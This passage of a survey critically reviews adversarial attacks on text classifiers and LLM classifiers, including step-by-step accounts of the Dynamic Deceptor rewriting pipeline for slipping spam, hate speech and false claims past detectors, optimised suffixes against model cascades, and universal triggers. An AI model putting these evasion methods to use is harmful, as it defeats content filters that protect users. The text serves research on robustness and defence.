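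SAFER's result is uncertain as well. In Bouri and Saoud's comparison, SAFER was only 9.5% accurate with the same model, dataset and attack, slightly below BERT with no defence. They ran TextFooler without a 10% limit on changed words, which may explain some of the difference, but the undefended models scored about the same in both studies. The voting setup may also have differed between the studies.

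### Detecting altered texts

A detector tries to reject altered inputs without changing the classifier. An ordinary proofreading tool can catch many of those that contain misspellings. When Dyrmishi and colleagues ran successful attacks through LanguageTool, it eliminated 87.4% of DeepWordBug's texts but only 7.3% of TextFooler's, which mostly contain correctly spelled words.

In *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, Tuck and Verma (2026) detect altered texts by looking for instability in the classifier. Their detector uses the gradient to find the 20 most influential words, masks them one at a time, and measures how far each mask moves the classifier's internal representation of the text. A small LSTM then uses these measurements to classify the text as altered or unaltered. On average, masking a word moved the representations of altered texts about twice as far as those of unaltered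 ones.

The detector classified 85.9% to 91.9% of texts correctly in tests with TextFooler, depending on the dataset and model. Across all three attacks, its accuracy ranged from 75.5% to 96.8%. It performed worse on some attacks that were not used in its training. When it was trained on DeepWordBug, its F1 score, which reflects both missed attacks and false alarms, was 0.943 on that attack but 0.649 on BERT-Attack.

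These tests used equal numbers of altered and unaltered texts, which makes false alarms seem less of a problem than they would be in practice. Suppose a detector catches 90% of altered messages and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. If 10 messages in 1,000 are altered, it will catch nine of them and flag 99 unaltered ones.

The attacks in these tests also took no account of the detector. If attackers can tell which texts it rejects, they can add "not rejected" to the goal function and keep searching. They may be able to evade it even without that feedback. Detection relies on altered texts being close to the point where the prediction changes, and TextFooler's often are because it stops at the first success. An attack that continued until the model was confident in the wrong label might produce more stable texts, but Tuck and Verma didn't test that either.

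### The 2025 benchmark

*Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (Wang and Lin, 2025) compared eight training methods on complete test sets. The table shows BERT's accuracy under TextFooler and each method's training time, measured with RoBERTa on SST, as a multiple of ordinary training time.

| Training method | SST | MR | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.6% | 3.9% | 1 |
| PGD | 8.7% | 12.9% | 6.3 |
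| FreeLB | 8.6% | 6.7% | 2.6 |
| TAVAT | 10.7% | 8.3% | 4.2 |
| Flooding-X | 11.6% | 5.4% | 1.2 |
| Label smoothing | 12.3% | 13.6% | 1.1 |
| Adversarial label smoothing | 15.5% | 11.1% | 1.2 |
| TTSO | 41.6% | 35.3% | 1.1 |
| TTSO++ | 43.3% | 38.1% | 1.1 |

PGD, FreeLB and TAVAT are adversarial training methods that add noise to the embeddings. They take the most time and help little, probably because most of the resulting embeddings don't correspond to any real word. The other methods discourage overconfidence. Flooding-X stops the training loss from falling too low, and label smoothing trains the model towards a probability such as 0.9 for the correct label instead of 1.

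TTSO and Wang and Lin's own TTSO++ perform far better than the other defences. During training, TTSO divides the model's raw scores by a "temperature" of 10 before turning them into probabilities. Wang and Lin credit the improvement to better-judged confidence, but it may instead be an artefact of rounding. To reach high probabilities despite the division, the model has to learn much larger gaps between its raw scores. If it then runs without the division, its highest probability may be so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to exactly 1.

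Suppose the correct label's raw score leads by 30 in a two-label task, and deleting an important word reduces the lead to 20. Both leads give a probability that rounds to 1 at ordinary computer precision, so TextFooler measures an importance of zero. If the leads were divided by 10, the probabilities would be 0.95 and 0.88, and the measured importance would be about 0.07. An attacker who can see the raw scores could do this division, and one who can't could search on a substitute model. Wang and Lin ran TextFooler and TextBugger with their default settings, so the benchmark doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from blocking the search through this rounding.

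TTSO++ raises the temperature by half the entropy of the model's predictions, so the temperature is higher when the model is unsure. With two labels the entropy is at most 0.69, so the temperature varies between 10 and about 10.35. Such a small change seems unlikely to explain a consistent benefit, and the lead of two or three points over TTSO may partly reflect chance differences between training runs. Even with TTSO++, TextFooler fooled BERT on more than half of the SST sentences that BERT had classified correctly.

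## Attacks on large language models used as classifiers

A large language model can classify text without training on the task. A developer writes an instruction, such as "Is this review positive or negative?", adds the review, and reads the label from the model's answer. Most of the attacks described so far are designed for a classifier that returns a score for each label. Against a prompted model, some of their steps fail and others take more computation.

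### What changes for the attacker

A service built on a language model may show only the answer and hide the probabilities behind it. As in any hard-label attack, the labels alone then give little information for ranking words by importance. If the model picks its words partly at random, an attacker can estimate a probability by sending the same text 20 times and counting the labels. But a true probability of 0.9 would give estimates from about 0.75 to 1. Ranking the words of a 20-word sentence would also take 400 queries, and TextFooler's average for an MR sentence would rise from 166 queries to more than 3,000. An attacker can instead use a label-only method such as PivotAttack's random masking, a substitute model, or a second language model that suggests which words matter.

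The success criterion also needs more care. Hard-label attacks such as LBA, by Guo and colleagues, assume that every query returns a label, but a language model may answer "mixed", refuse, or write a sentence that mentions both labels. If the goal function counts any output except the correct label as a success, the success rate will include texts that the model refused to classify. If it counts only a specific wrong label, it will miss cases where a spam filter gets no usable answer and lets the message through.

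Random variation in a model's answers can produce false successes. Suppose a model labels a review correctly 90% of the time, and an attack tries 20 variants that leave this probability unchanged. The chance of at least one wrong answer is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Sending each apparent success five more times and requiring at least three wrong answers would reject more than 99% of these false successes. Setting the model's temperature to 0, so that it always picks the most likely token, removes most of the variation.

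Each repeat costs money if the victim is a commercial model. *Toward a Safer Web* (2025) criticises many attacks on misinformation detectors for assuming access to scores and overlooking query limits and prices.

Changes to either the instruction or the input can alter the model's answer. In *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) applied TextFooler and DeepWordBug to the instruction and left the inputs unchanged. Averaged over Llama 3 8B and Flan-T5 Large on three classification tasks, TextFooler's changes removed 17.4% of the original accuracy and DeepWordBug's removed 7.7%, so an accuracy of 90% would fall to about 74% or 83%. When the model first tried to correct the instruction, the losses shrank to 13.0% and 1.6%. An attacker can't usually edit the developer's instruction, so a realistic attack should delete words only from the input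 when ranking their importance.

### Rewriting by cooperating language models

A language model can also serve as the transformation, rewriting the whole text instead of replacing single words. Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, built an attack called Dynamic Deceptor, which needs only the victim's label:

1. The victim model classifies the text. The attack continues only if the label is correct.
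2. A second model explains what might have led to that label, such as the phrase "free offer" in a spam message.
3. A third model turns the explanation into instructions for rewriting this particular text.
4. A fourth model follows the instructions.
5. A fifth model rates the new text's similarity to the original from 1 to 10, and the victim classifies it. The attack succeeds if the label is wrong and the rating reaches a threshold.
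6. Otherwise, the explanation and instructions are revised using this feedback, for up to eight rounds.

In the main experiments, one model filled all five roles, with a different prompt for each. The explanation replaces word importance ranking, but it is only a guess at what influenced the victim. Static Deceptor, a version that uses less compute, skips the explanation and the tailored instructions.

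The experiments covered four tasks and attacked only harmful texts: spam (two datasets), hateful or offensive tweets, toxic comments and false political statements. The second spam dataset had 300 texts and the others had 100 each. The table gives success rates on the texts that the victim had classified correctly. PromptAttack is an earlier method in which a language model follows fixed instructions to add typos, swap in synonyms or paraphrase the text.

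| Dataset | GPT-4o: Dynamic | Static | PromptAttack | Llama-3-70B: Dynamic | Static | PromptAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMS spam | 51.5% | 25.3% | 1.0% | 63.5% | 74.0% | 0% |
| Second spam set | 47.4% | 44.1% | 0% | 61.3% | 75.4% | 0% |
| Hate speech | 96.8% | 92.0% | 0% | 98.9% | 89.7% | 1.1% |
| Toxic comments | 75.0% | 75.0% | 0% | 86.0% | 60.0% | 0% |
| False statements | 65.5% | 63.1% | 1.2% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

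PromptAttack almost always failed, which suggests that small edits made without feedback rarely fool these models. A search that tried hundreds of small edits might do better.

In many of the successful attacks on hate speech and toxicity detection, the victim model probably made no error. In one printed example, the instructions were to write a version that "removes any hateful or offensive language", and the rewritten tweet replaced a slur with "this person". A classifier may well be right to stop labelling that tweet hateful. Every successful hate-speech rewrite also fooled a separate classifier, as one would expect if the hatred had been removed. Sultana and colleagues acknowledge that the new texts were often less aggressive. Yet GPT-4o gave its hate-speech rewrites an average similarity rating of 8.6, the highest among the four datasets with reported ratings.

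Some of the false statements changed in a similar way. One claimed that a congressman was "responsible for" a federal loan guarantee, and the new version said only that he "supported" it. This weaker claim could be true even though the first was false.

The spam results are more convincing. One message that told the reader to call a number about an announcement became a polite note about a billing change with the same number, so it would still serve the spammer's purpose. But the rewrites often replaced links and phone numbers with placeholders. An attacker could restore the originals, as the team suggests, though the filter might then recognise the message as spam. Static Deceptor's higher spam rates against Llama are also doubtful, because many of its texts kept only fragments of the original message.

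Repeated runs gave noticeably different results. With apparently identical settings, Dynamic Deceptor's success rate against GPT-4o on toxic comments was 75% in one set of results and 69% in another. Small differences in success rate are therefore weak evidence that one attack is better than another.

Dynamic Deceptor cost an average of 7 cents per text with GPT-4o, and Static Deceptor 1.5 cents. The fluent output was hard to filter out. A detector that looks for unlikely word sequences missed at least 94% of GPT-4o's rewrites when set to wrongly flag 1% of ordinary texts.

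Other systems that use language models to rewrite texts have had mixed success. *CAMOUFLAGE* (2025) reports an average success rate of 46.92% against four misinformation detectors that check claims against evidence, including two commercial services. The attack saw only the detectors' labels. In *Training-Free versus Training-Based Intent Classification in LLMs* (2026), GPT-4o disguised maths problems at three levels of difficulty, with the hardest written as bug reports. From the easiest level to the hardest, GPT-5 identified the intent of 98%, 98% and 64% of the problems, and the smaller GPT-5-Nano 93%, 64% and 34%. These rewrites change much more than a word swap does, and GPT-4o did not adapt them to the classifiers' answers.

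### Recent word searches that still need scores

Two recent word-level attacks show how much a search can depend on scores. Neither study used a large language model as the victim.

*Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) extends an earlier beam search. BeamAttack ranks the words in a text either by masking each in turn or by using LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the victim's scores on many altered copies of the text. The team reduced LIME's usual 5,000 copies to 500, which is still a lot of queries to make before replacing a word. BeamAttack can replace a word with one from a masked language model, delete it or leave it unchanged. After finding several texts that fool the victim, it keeps the one closest in meaning to the original according to an automatic measure.

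Across five misinformation tasks, BeamAttack succeeded on 80% to 100% of texts against BERT and 87% to 100% against a RoBERTa model with adversarial training. The paper's headline figure of over 99% matches only the average for the LSTM, while the averages for BERT and RoBERTa are about 95% and 97%.

Human judges rated the altered texts much lower than the automatic measure did. The measure gave the attack's texts for RoBERTa in the fact-checking task an average of 0.84 out of 1. In a sample made up almost entirely of those texts, the judges found that 7% kept their original meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. The attack changed one claim from "Rage Against the Machine stopped being together" to "Rage Against the Machine stopped being pants". In fact-checking, a change of meaning can easily turn a false claim into a true one, so the success rate greatly overstates how often the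 classifier was wrong.

BeamAttack would also be expensive to run against a commercial language model. Against a BERT propaganda detector, it kept 60 texts and tried 80 replacements for each, which takes up to 4,800 queries per search step. At a tenth of a cent per query, one step would cost up to $4.80. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024) reports that the original BeamAttack tried to send too many queries even with reduced settings.

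*Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) presents the other attack, a genetic algorithm called GAversary. It picks words at random, looks for replacements that fit the four words on either side, and keeps the one that moves the victim's scores furthest towards the wrong label. The table shows the results for BERT on MR. The A2T attack ranks words by gradient.

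| Attack | Accuracy after attack | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2% | | |
| A2T | 59.8% | 12.0% | 18 |
| BAE | 36.5% | 13.7% | 63 |
| GAversary | 19.5% | 20.7% | 133 |

GAversary has no limit on sentence similarity and doesn't check parts of speech, so looser constraints may explain much of its lead. On AG's News, it lowered BERT's accuracy only from 95.1% to 73.2%.

The algorithm uses scores to choose parents by how close each text is to changing the prediction. With only labels, it could not rank the texts that still get the correct label, so the search would be random until a text happened to change the prediction.

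### Attacks on model cascades

Many services reduce costs with a cascade, which tries a small model first. A decision module, usually another small language model, then either accepts the small model's answer or passes the text to a larger model. Sun, Chen and Li (2026), in *When Efficiency Backfires*, attacked both the small model and the decision module. If the small model gives a wrong answer and the decision module accepts it, the large model never processes the text.

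The attack adds a short suffix of unrelated words to the input. It chooses the tokens with GCG, the descendant of HotFlip. It first picks two tokens that push the small model towards a wrong answer, then two that influence the decision module, and repeats both steps once for a total of eight. For the decision module, it gives priority to tokens that leave the small model's wrong answer in place. The printed examples have a different suffix for each text.

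The first cascade used GPT-2 as the small model, BERT as the decision module and Phi-3-medium as the large model. The attacker had full access to GPT-2 and BERT. Each test set had 200 texts.

| Dataset | Accuracy without suffix | Random suffix | Optimised suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold-price headlines | 78.0% | 69.5% | 23.0% |
| Court rulings | 71.0% | 65.5% | 21.0% |
| IMDB | 82.0% | 74.5% | 24.0% |
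| AG's News | 78.0% | 69.5% | 19.5% |

Random suffixes did some damage, but suffixes found by the search did far more. Some of the successful attacks may not be fair tests of the model. The headline task is to decide whether gold prices are rising or falling, and several suffixes added to headlines about falling prices contain words such as "climb" or "rises". These words add conflicting evidence to the text, even if a reader would ignore the suffix.

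The team also reused suffixes found on the GPT-2 cascade against commercial models, without a new search.

| Models in the cascade | Cascade: before | After | Largest model alone: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o | 93.5% | 76.0% | 94.5% | 87.0% |
| Grok 3 mini, Claude Opus 4.5 | 94.0% | 74.5% | 94.0% | 88.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.0% | 75.5% | 92.0% | 89.0% |
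| Claude 3 Haiku, Kimi K2, GPT-5.1 | 92.0% | 72.5% | 95.0% | 90.0% |

Gemini fell from 92% to 89%, and the cascade built on Gemini lost 31. Gemini's drop is only six texts out of 200, which could be chance or the effect of any stray words.

For a cascade of two models, the extra error compared with using the large model alone is

s · (e_small − e_large),

where s is the share of texts for which the cascade accepts the small model's answer, and the two error rates are for those texts only. With the suffixes, the Gemini cascade made 13.5 points more errors than Gemini alone. If it accepted the small model's answer on 75% of texts, the small model's error rate on them must have been 18 points higher than Gemini's. Sun and colleagues argue that cascades are generally more error-prone than their strongest model, but this requires the large model to do better on the texts it never sees. Without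 an attack, their first cascade scored 78% on headlines and its large model only 76%.

These suffixes are fairly easy to spot, unlike fluent rewrites. A filter that removes odd character patterns raised accuracy on attacked headlines from 23% to 50%, but it also altered some ordinary inputs.

### Comparison with fine-tuned BERT

Few experiments have attacked language models and BERT-style classifiers under the same constraints. Chen and colleagues came closest by applying the same limits to every model they attacked with OASIS. On SST, the attack succeeded almost as often against a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 language model as against DistilBERT.

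Models that are prompted without fine-tuning may be more vulnerable to attack. Liang and colleagues tested PivotAttack on prompted and fine-tuned models, and describe the prompted ones as highly vulnerable and the fine-tuned ones as more robust. One of the models they attacked, Qwen2.5-1.5B, is much smaller than GPT-4o, so the result may not apply to larger models.

We cannot compare Dynamic Deceptor's success rates directly with TextFooler's. GPT-4o's rewrites had average cosine similarities between 0.46 and 0.65 on a version of TextFooler's sentence encoder, far below TextFooler's minimum of 0.878 for each replacement. Dynamic Deceptor also attacked only harmful texts and had access only to labels. The cascade attack adds words instead of replacing them, so its results aren't comparable with TextFooler's either.

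The newest model attacked in these experiments is Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the only attack on it reused suffixes found on much older models. None of these studies ran a word-level or character-level search directly against it, so they don't show how often such a search would succeed.

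## Universal triggers: one phrase for every input

Nearly all the attacks described so far run a new search for each text. Wallace and colleagues instead search once for a few words that push the victim model towards a chosen label, whatever text follows them. They reuse HotFlip's gradient estimate but apply it to many texts at once.

### The objective

Let t be the trigger, x an input, [t; x] the input with the trigger in front, and ỹ the label the attacker wants. The search looks for the trigger that minimises

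E[J([t; x], ỹ)], with x drawn from D,

where D is the distribution of inputs, E is the average over it, and J is the loss for the target label.

An attacker can't compute the average over every possible review, so they use a sample. To make the model classify positive reviews as negative, Wallace and colleagues searched for a trigger using positive reviews from SST's development set, then measured its effect on the test set. The reported accuracies therefore come from reviews not used in the search.

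### The search

1. Choose the trigger's length, fill every slot with "the", and put the result in front of each review in a batch.
2. Run the model on the batch and compute the gradient of the target label's loss with respect to the embedding of each trigger word. Average these gradients over the batch to get ḡ.
3. For each slot, score every word w in the vocabulary by (e(w) − e(current word)) · ḡ. The lowest scores predict the largest falls in loss. Keep the best 20 or so.
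4. Working from left to right, try the shortlisted words in each slot, compute the real average loss on the batch, and keep the best trigger. A beam search keeps several.
5. Repeat until the trigger stops improving.

Suppose the trigger is a single "the" and the batch has three positive reviews. The table shows the estimated change in the loss for "negative" if another word replaces "the". (The numbers are invented.)

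| Replacement | Review 1 | Review 2 | Review 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| harbour | −2.1 | +0.6 | +0.3 | −0.4 |
| cardigan | −0.8 | −0.7 | −0.9 | −0.8 |
| Tuesday | −0.2 | −1.5 | +0.5 | −0.4 |

An attack on the first review alone would choose "harbour", which makes the other two reviews harder to misclassify. The trigger search chooses "cardigan", which isn't the best word for either of the first two reviews but makes all three easier to misclassify. The change from "the" to "cardigan" is the same vector in every review, so the search can compute the word's value in the last column from one dot product with the averaged gradient, without filling in the rest of the table.

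Testing a shortlist in step 4 gave much better results than taking the candidate ranked first by the gradient, which is consistent with Su, Nakov and Cardie's later test of such rankings. Beam search gave little or no benefit on classification, so Wallace and colleagues kept only one trigger at a time for SNLI and for the word-level attack on SST. Searches from different starting points ended with similar losses, which suggests that a model has many triggers of roughly equal strength.

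### What comes from HotFlip and what is new

The estimate in step 3 and the idea of combining it with a beam search both come from HotFlip. HotFlip uses the gradient from one text, whereas the trigger search averages the gradient over a batch.

A universal trigger also has a fixed position. HotFlip compares possible changes throughout the text to choose where to make them. The trigger search edits only the trigger's slots, at the front or end of the input, and can revise each slot any number of times.

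Finally, the trigger search has no similarity constraint. Under its strict limits on word replacements, HotFlip found adversarial examples for only 2% of the SST sentences. A trigger can use nearly any word in the vocabulary because it replaces nothing in the original text. For sentiment, the main restriction was the ban on sentiment words.

This freedom probably accounts for much of the difference in success between the two attacks. It also changes the argument that the correct label stays the same. For a word-replacement attack, that argument depends on the new word meaning the same as the old one, while for a trigger attack it depends on readers ignoring the added words. That seems reasonable for nonsense words in front of a film review, but less so in tasks where one extra word can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

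### Results on sentiment

Adding "zoning tapping fiennes" to positive reviews reduced accuracy to 29.1% for an LSTM that reads text in both directions, a small network by current standards. Adding "comedy comedy blutarsky" to negative reviews reduced the same model's accuracy from 86.6% to 23.6%. Longer triggers were more effective. Accuracy on positive reviews was 46% with a one-word trigger and 13% with a ten-word trigger.

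Wallace and colleagues also attacked a model that uses ELMo, a network whose embedding for each word depends on the surrounding text. This left no fixed list of word embeddings to search, so they built each trigger as a single four-character "word", one character at a time. The best trigger lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 89.1% to 51.5%, and another had a similar effect on negative reviews.

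### Results on SNLI

For SNLI, the trigger was a single word placed before the second sentence. The search averaged the gradients of two models, ESIM and DA, which compare the two sentences in different ways. It did not use a third model, DA-ELMo. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost, averaged over the five best triggers for each correct label.

| Correct label | ESIM | DA | DA-ELMo (not used in the search) |
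|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 88.7 | 89.0 | 90.3 |
| Neutral | 80.9 | 63.7 | 64.1 |
| Contradiction | 8.0 | 18.2 | 19.4 |

The models had classified about 90% of the entailment pairs correctly, and these triggers reduced that to almost zero. "Nobody" reduced DA-ELMo's accuracy on these pairs from 90.88% to 0.50%. On entailment and contradiction, DA-ELMo lost even more accuracy than the two models used in the search, so these triggers transferred completely, at least between models trained on the same data.

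But "nobody" is a poor example of a harmless addition, because a reader might well take it as negating the sentence that follows. The same is true of other strong triggers, such as "never", "nothing" and "none".

Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020), in *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, studied this problem in fact-checking, where a model decides whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or does neither. They searched for single-word triggers against a RoBERTa model, first with the usual objective and then with an added term that favors triggers that keep the claim similar to the original. Eight of the 18 best triggers in the first search were negation words, compared with one in the second.

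The model's F1 score on supported claims started at 0.938. Triggers meant to make it answer "refuted" cut this to 0.060 on average without the similarity term, but only to 0.702 with it. Much of the original effect therefore probably came from triggers that changed the correct answer. Some of the gap may instead arise because the similarity term makes the search harder in general and can exclude words that would have fooled the model without changing the correct answer.

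Atanasova and colleagues also had GPT-2 write new claims that contained the triggers, because a loose word at the front of a claim reads awkwardly. The new claims read well, but each was written for a particular piece of evidence, so this version of the attack is not universal.

### Triggers and biases in the training data

Crowd workers wrote the second sentence in each SNLI pair, and they tended to use certain words for certain labels. A quick way to contradict a caption about a man playing football, for example, is to write that nobody is playing or that the man is sleeping. A model can then learn to predict contradiction from "nobody" or "sleeping" without comparing the two sentences.

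To test whether triggers exploit such habits, Wallace and colleagues calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each word and each label:

PMI(word, label) = log [p(word, label) / (p(word) · p(label))].

The fraction divides how often the word and the label occur together by how often they would if they were unrelated. Suppose "nobody" occurs in 0.3% of the sentences and a third of all pairs are contradictions. If the word and the label were unrelated, 0.1% of pairs would have both, and the PMI would be 0. If every sentence with "nobody" were a contradiction, 0.3% would have both, and the PMI would be log 3, or about 1.1. The actual calculation also adds 100 to each count so that rare words don't get extreme scores.

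The trigger "nobody" had the highest PMI with the contradiction label of any word in the dataset. Three other triggers for that label, "sleeps", "nothing" and "cats", were in the top 0.2%. The pattern was weaker for other labels. "Conspicuous", a trigger for entailment, ranked below more than three-quarters of the vocabulary.

An attacker with the training data can also find triggers by counting words, without a gradient search. Wallace and colleagues took three words with very high PMI for contradiction, including "no" and "tv", and put each in front of entailment examples. DA's accuracy on those examples fell to between 1% and 4%.

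The models may resist triggers on contradiction pairs because of another bias. SNLI models tend to predict entailment when the second sentence repeats many words from the first. A fixed trigger can't exploit this, because the words it would need to repeat differ from pair to pair.

Bias explains less of the success on sentiment. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2020) compared the most damaging of 256 random word sequences with the result of a gradient search. These are the accuracies with three-word triggers, using an LSTM for sentiment and ESIM for SNLI.

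| Examples | No trigger | Best of 256 random sequences | Gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, entailment | 89.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| SNLI, neutral | 86.5% | 17.4% | 0.1% |
| SNLI, contradiction | 79.8% | 61.5% | 47.2% |
| SST, positive | 89.0% | 49.2% | 18.9% |
| SST, negative | 82.6% | 32.8% | 9.1% |

On entailment, almost any set of unrelated words works as a trigger, so a near-total success rate there is very little evidence that the search is effective. The model may not even be making an error, since adding unrelated words to the second sentence can mean that it no longer follows from the first. On sentiment, the gradient search clearly finds triggers that random trials miss.

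In image recognition, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack*, describe universal perturbations designed to make a classifier output "sea lion", in which people can make out shapes like a sea lion. The output depends more on the perturbation than on the picture, which acts as background noise. Similarly, a word such as "nobody" in SNLI seems to push the model's output so strongly towards one label that the rest of the sentence hardly matters.

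### Triggers that sound natural

A simple frequency filter could catch the trigger "zoning tapping fiennes". Song and colleagues found that its words occur an average of 14 times in SST, compared with 6,700 for words in ordinary reviews.

Their own attack, NUTS, searches for phrases closer to normal English. It uses a text generator that turns a list of random numbers into a phrase. NUTS adjusts the numbers by gradient descent to raise the victim model's loss, instead of swapping words. It keeps the numbers within a fixed distance of their starting values because the generator produces poor English from unusual inputs. It runs this search from 256 starting points and picks the phrase with the best balance of damage and fluency.

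"Combined energy efficiency" lowered the LSTM's accuracy on negative reviews from 82.57% to 19.96%, and an eight-word phrase lowered it to 8.55%. Triggers of the same lengths from the older method lowered it further, to 9.10% and 2.85%, so natural wording makes the attack somewhat less effective. When crowd workers saw whole texts, they judged 44% of those with NUTS triggers to be natural, compared with 23% for the older triggers and 83% for unaltered texts.

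The NUTS triggers also transferred to another model and another dataset. Those found on the LSTM lowered BERT's accuracy on SST by 14 points for positive reviews and 51 for negative ones. Triggers found on SST lowered the accuracy of an LSTM trained on IMDB by 18 to 29 points, even though IMDB's reviews are much longer.

On SNLI, fluency makes the problem of changed labels worse. One NUTS trigger, "he was jailed", cut accuracy on entailment pairs to 0.06%. A picture caption rarely supports the claim that someone was jailed, so a second sentence that begins with this claim no longer follows from the caption, and the model's changed answer is correct.

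*Universal Adversarial Triggers* (Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a more recent attempt, has a similar flaw on sentiment classification. It kept the original search but allowed only words that fit common patterns, such as adverb–adjective–noun, and penalised triggers to which GPT-2 assigned low probability. The resulting "sensible triggers" lowered accuracy on SST from 91% to 4% for positive reviews and from 89% to 12% for negative ones.

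These figures cannot be fairly compared with the 29.1% that Wallace and colleagues reported in 2019, although they look much stronger, because this attack was allowed to use sentiment words. Its best triggers include "irredeemably disgusting garbage" and "wondrously radiant vitality". A review that opens with the first of these contains a harsh judgement, and a reader might also call it negative. With sentiment words allowed, even random sampling found "pointless sooooo lifeless", which reduced accuracy to 11%.

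Arockiaraj and colleagues also used triggers for adversarial training. In each of 100 rounds, they found new triggers and retrained the model on reviews with triggers in front. Accuracy rose from 3% to 49% on attacked negative reviews and from 82.5% to 83.9% on ordinary reviews. As with word replacements, finding new examples in each round probably mattered, since Zhang and colleagues report that image classifiers gained little from training on a fixed set of universal perturbations. However, all the triggers in the training reviews were at the start, so the model may partly have learned to discount the first few words of a review, which would not help against a trigger at the end.

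### Searching without any data

The original method needs labelled examples, about 900 for SST and 9,000 for SNLI. *MINIMAL* (Singla, Parekh and colleagues, 2021) removed this requirement by using the model to generate substitutes, an idea that came from attacks on image classifiers.

MINIMAL starts with a row of "the"s and replaces the words one after another, using HotFlip's estimate, to make the model as confident as possible in one label. The result is a "class impression", a text that shows what the model associates with that label. One for positive sentiment included "energizes", "captivated", "artistry" and "passion". MINIMAL then runs the ordinary trigger search on a few hundred class impressions instead of real examples.

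The table shows accuracy on real test examples.

| Examples | No trigger | Trigger found with real data | Trigger found by MINIMAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST, positive | 93.6% | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| SST, negative | 80.3% | 7.9% | 8.1% |
| SNLI, entailment | 91% | 0.06% | 0.06% |

On SNLI, both searches found the same word, "nobody". This makes sense if triggers come from biases in the training data, because the model learns those biases and an attacker can find them in either the data or the model. Singla and colleagues found that words in the class impressions also tend to have high PMI with their label.

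The 9.6% on positive reviews deserves some suspicion. The team intended to exclude sentiment words, but "useless" evidently got through. It appears twice in MINIMAL's trigger, "useless endurance useless", and also in the trigger from real data. The trigger for negative reviews, "compassionately hickenlooper gaghan", is more convincing. Results were weaker on a third task, deciding whether two sentences are paraphrases. Accuracy fell from 95% to 45% on one label and from 80.9% to 61.6% on the other, well short of the drop of more than 70% described in the paper's text.

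MINIMAL still requires white-box access, because both stages use gradients. Singla and colleagues give Google's sentiment service as an example of a system with private training data, but that service returns only scores. An attacker would have to run MINIMAL on another model and hope the trigger transfers.

### Triggers for newer models

Researchers later applied the same kind of search to prompts for generative language models. Attacks can also target language models used as classifiers.

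Soor, Ghosh and Sur (2025), in *Universal Adversarial Suffixes Using Calibrated Gumbel–Softmax Relaxation*, looked for one suffix of four to ten tokens that would work across five tasks, including sentiment and paraphrase detection. They averaged the loss over examples from all five and blended tokens with the Gumbel-softmax technique that GBDA had used on single texts. To keep the search from simply exploiting a bias toward answering "yes", they also banned label words such as "yes" from the suffix and subtracted the model's preference for each answer without the question.

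They report that suffixes found on one model lowered accuracy on others. But the three models had only 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and some could barely do the tasks. Without worked examples in the prompt, TinyLlama scored 45% on sentiment before any attack, while guessing would give about 50%. When a model starts that low, a further drop is weak evidence that the suffix works.

In *FlipJev*, Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026) tested a stronger system, the commercial model Jev, which returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. They used documents from nine datasets and asked Jev yes-or-no questions about them, such as whether a news item is about sport. For each dataset, they used ten documents to find one short suffix, which could not contain words related to the subject of the question. They left sentiment out of the main results because added text can change a review's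 sentiment.

The universal suffixes changed 43% of Jev's answers on 264 new documents that it had classified correctly and confidently, while a neutral note changed none. Separate searches for individual documents succeeded on only 32% of 180 documents, but each search could use at most 2,000 queries, while the search for a universal suffix could use about 50,000, testing up to 5,000 candidates on ten documents each.

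Liu and colleagues then tested each suffix on the other eight datasets, where the question was also different. One suffix changed between 90% and 100% of the answers on five of those datasets. But the average over all 72 pairings of suffix and dataset was 18%, and in 51 of them the suffix changed fewer than a fifth of the answers.

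## Attacks that reuse what they learned on other inputs

TextFooler starts from nothing with each new text, while a universal trigger is the same for every text. Between these extremes are attacks that prepare something on earlier texts and then apply it to new ones. Four examples differ in what they fix in advance:

| Method | Fixed in advance | Depends on the new text | Queries per new text |
|---|---|---|---|
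| Network that imitates HotFlip | The network | Which characters change, and to what | 0 |
| Substitution dictionary | A scored list of word swaps | Which swaps apply, and how many the attack needs | About 30 |
| Replacement rules | The rules | Whether and where a pattern occurs | 0 |
| One vector added to every token | The vector | Only the number of tokens | 0, but the attacker must be able to alter embeddings |

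### A network that imitates HotFlip

*White-to-Black* trains a network called DistFlip to predict HotFlip's next flip from the text alone, without computing a gradient. For training data, the researchers ran HotFlip on 13,815 toxic comments, attacking their own classifier until the probability it gave the toxic label fell below 0.15. Each flip became a training example containing the text before the flip, the position HotFlip chose and the new character. This produced 46,000 to 64,000 examples, depending on the search.

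The table shows how many flips each method needed to change the prediction of the team's own classifier, and how long an attack took compared with DistFlip.

| Attack | Average flips | Relative time |
|---|---|---|
| HotFlip, 5 texts kept | 4.6 | 19 |
| HotFlip, 10 texts kept | 4.5 | 39 |
| HotFlip with exact tests of many flips | 3.2 | 108 |
| DistFlip | 5.05 | 1 |
| Random flips | 56.0 | |

DistFlip runs at the same speed whichever search produced its training examples, so the team could use the best search even though it was the slowest. A version trained on the search that kept five texts needed 8.6 flips.

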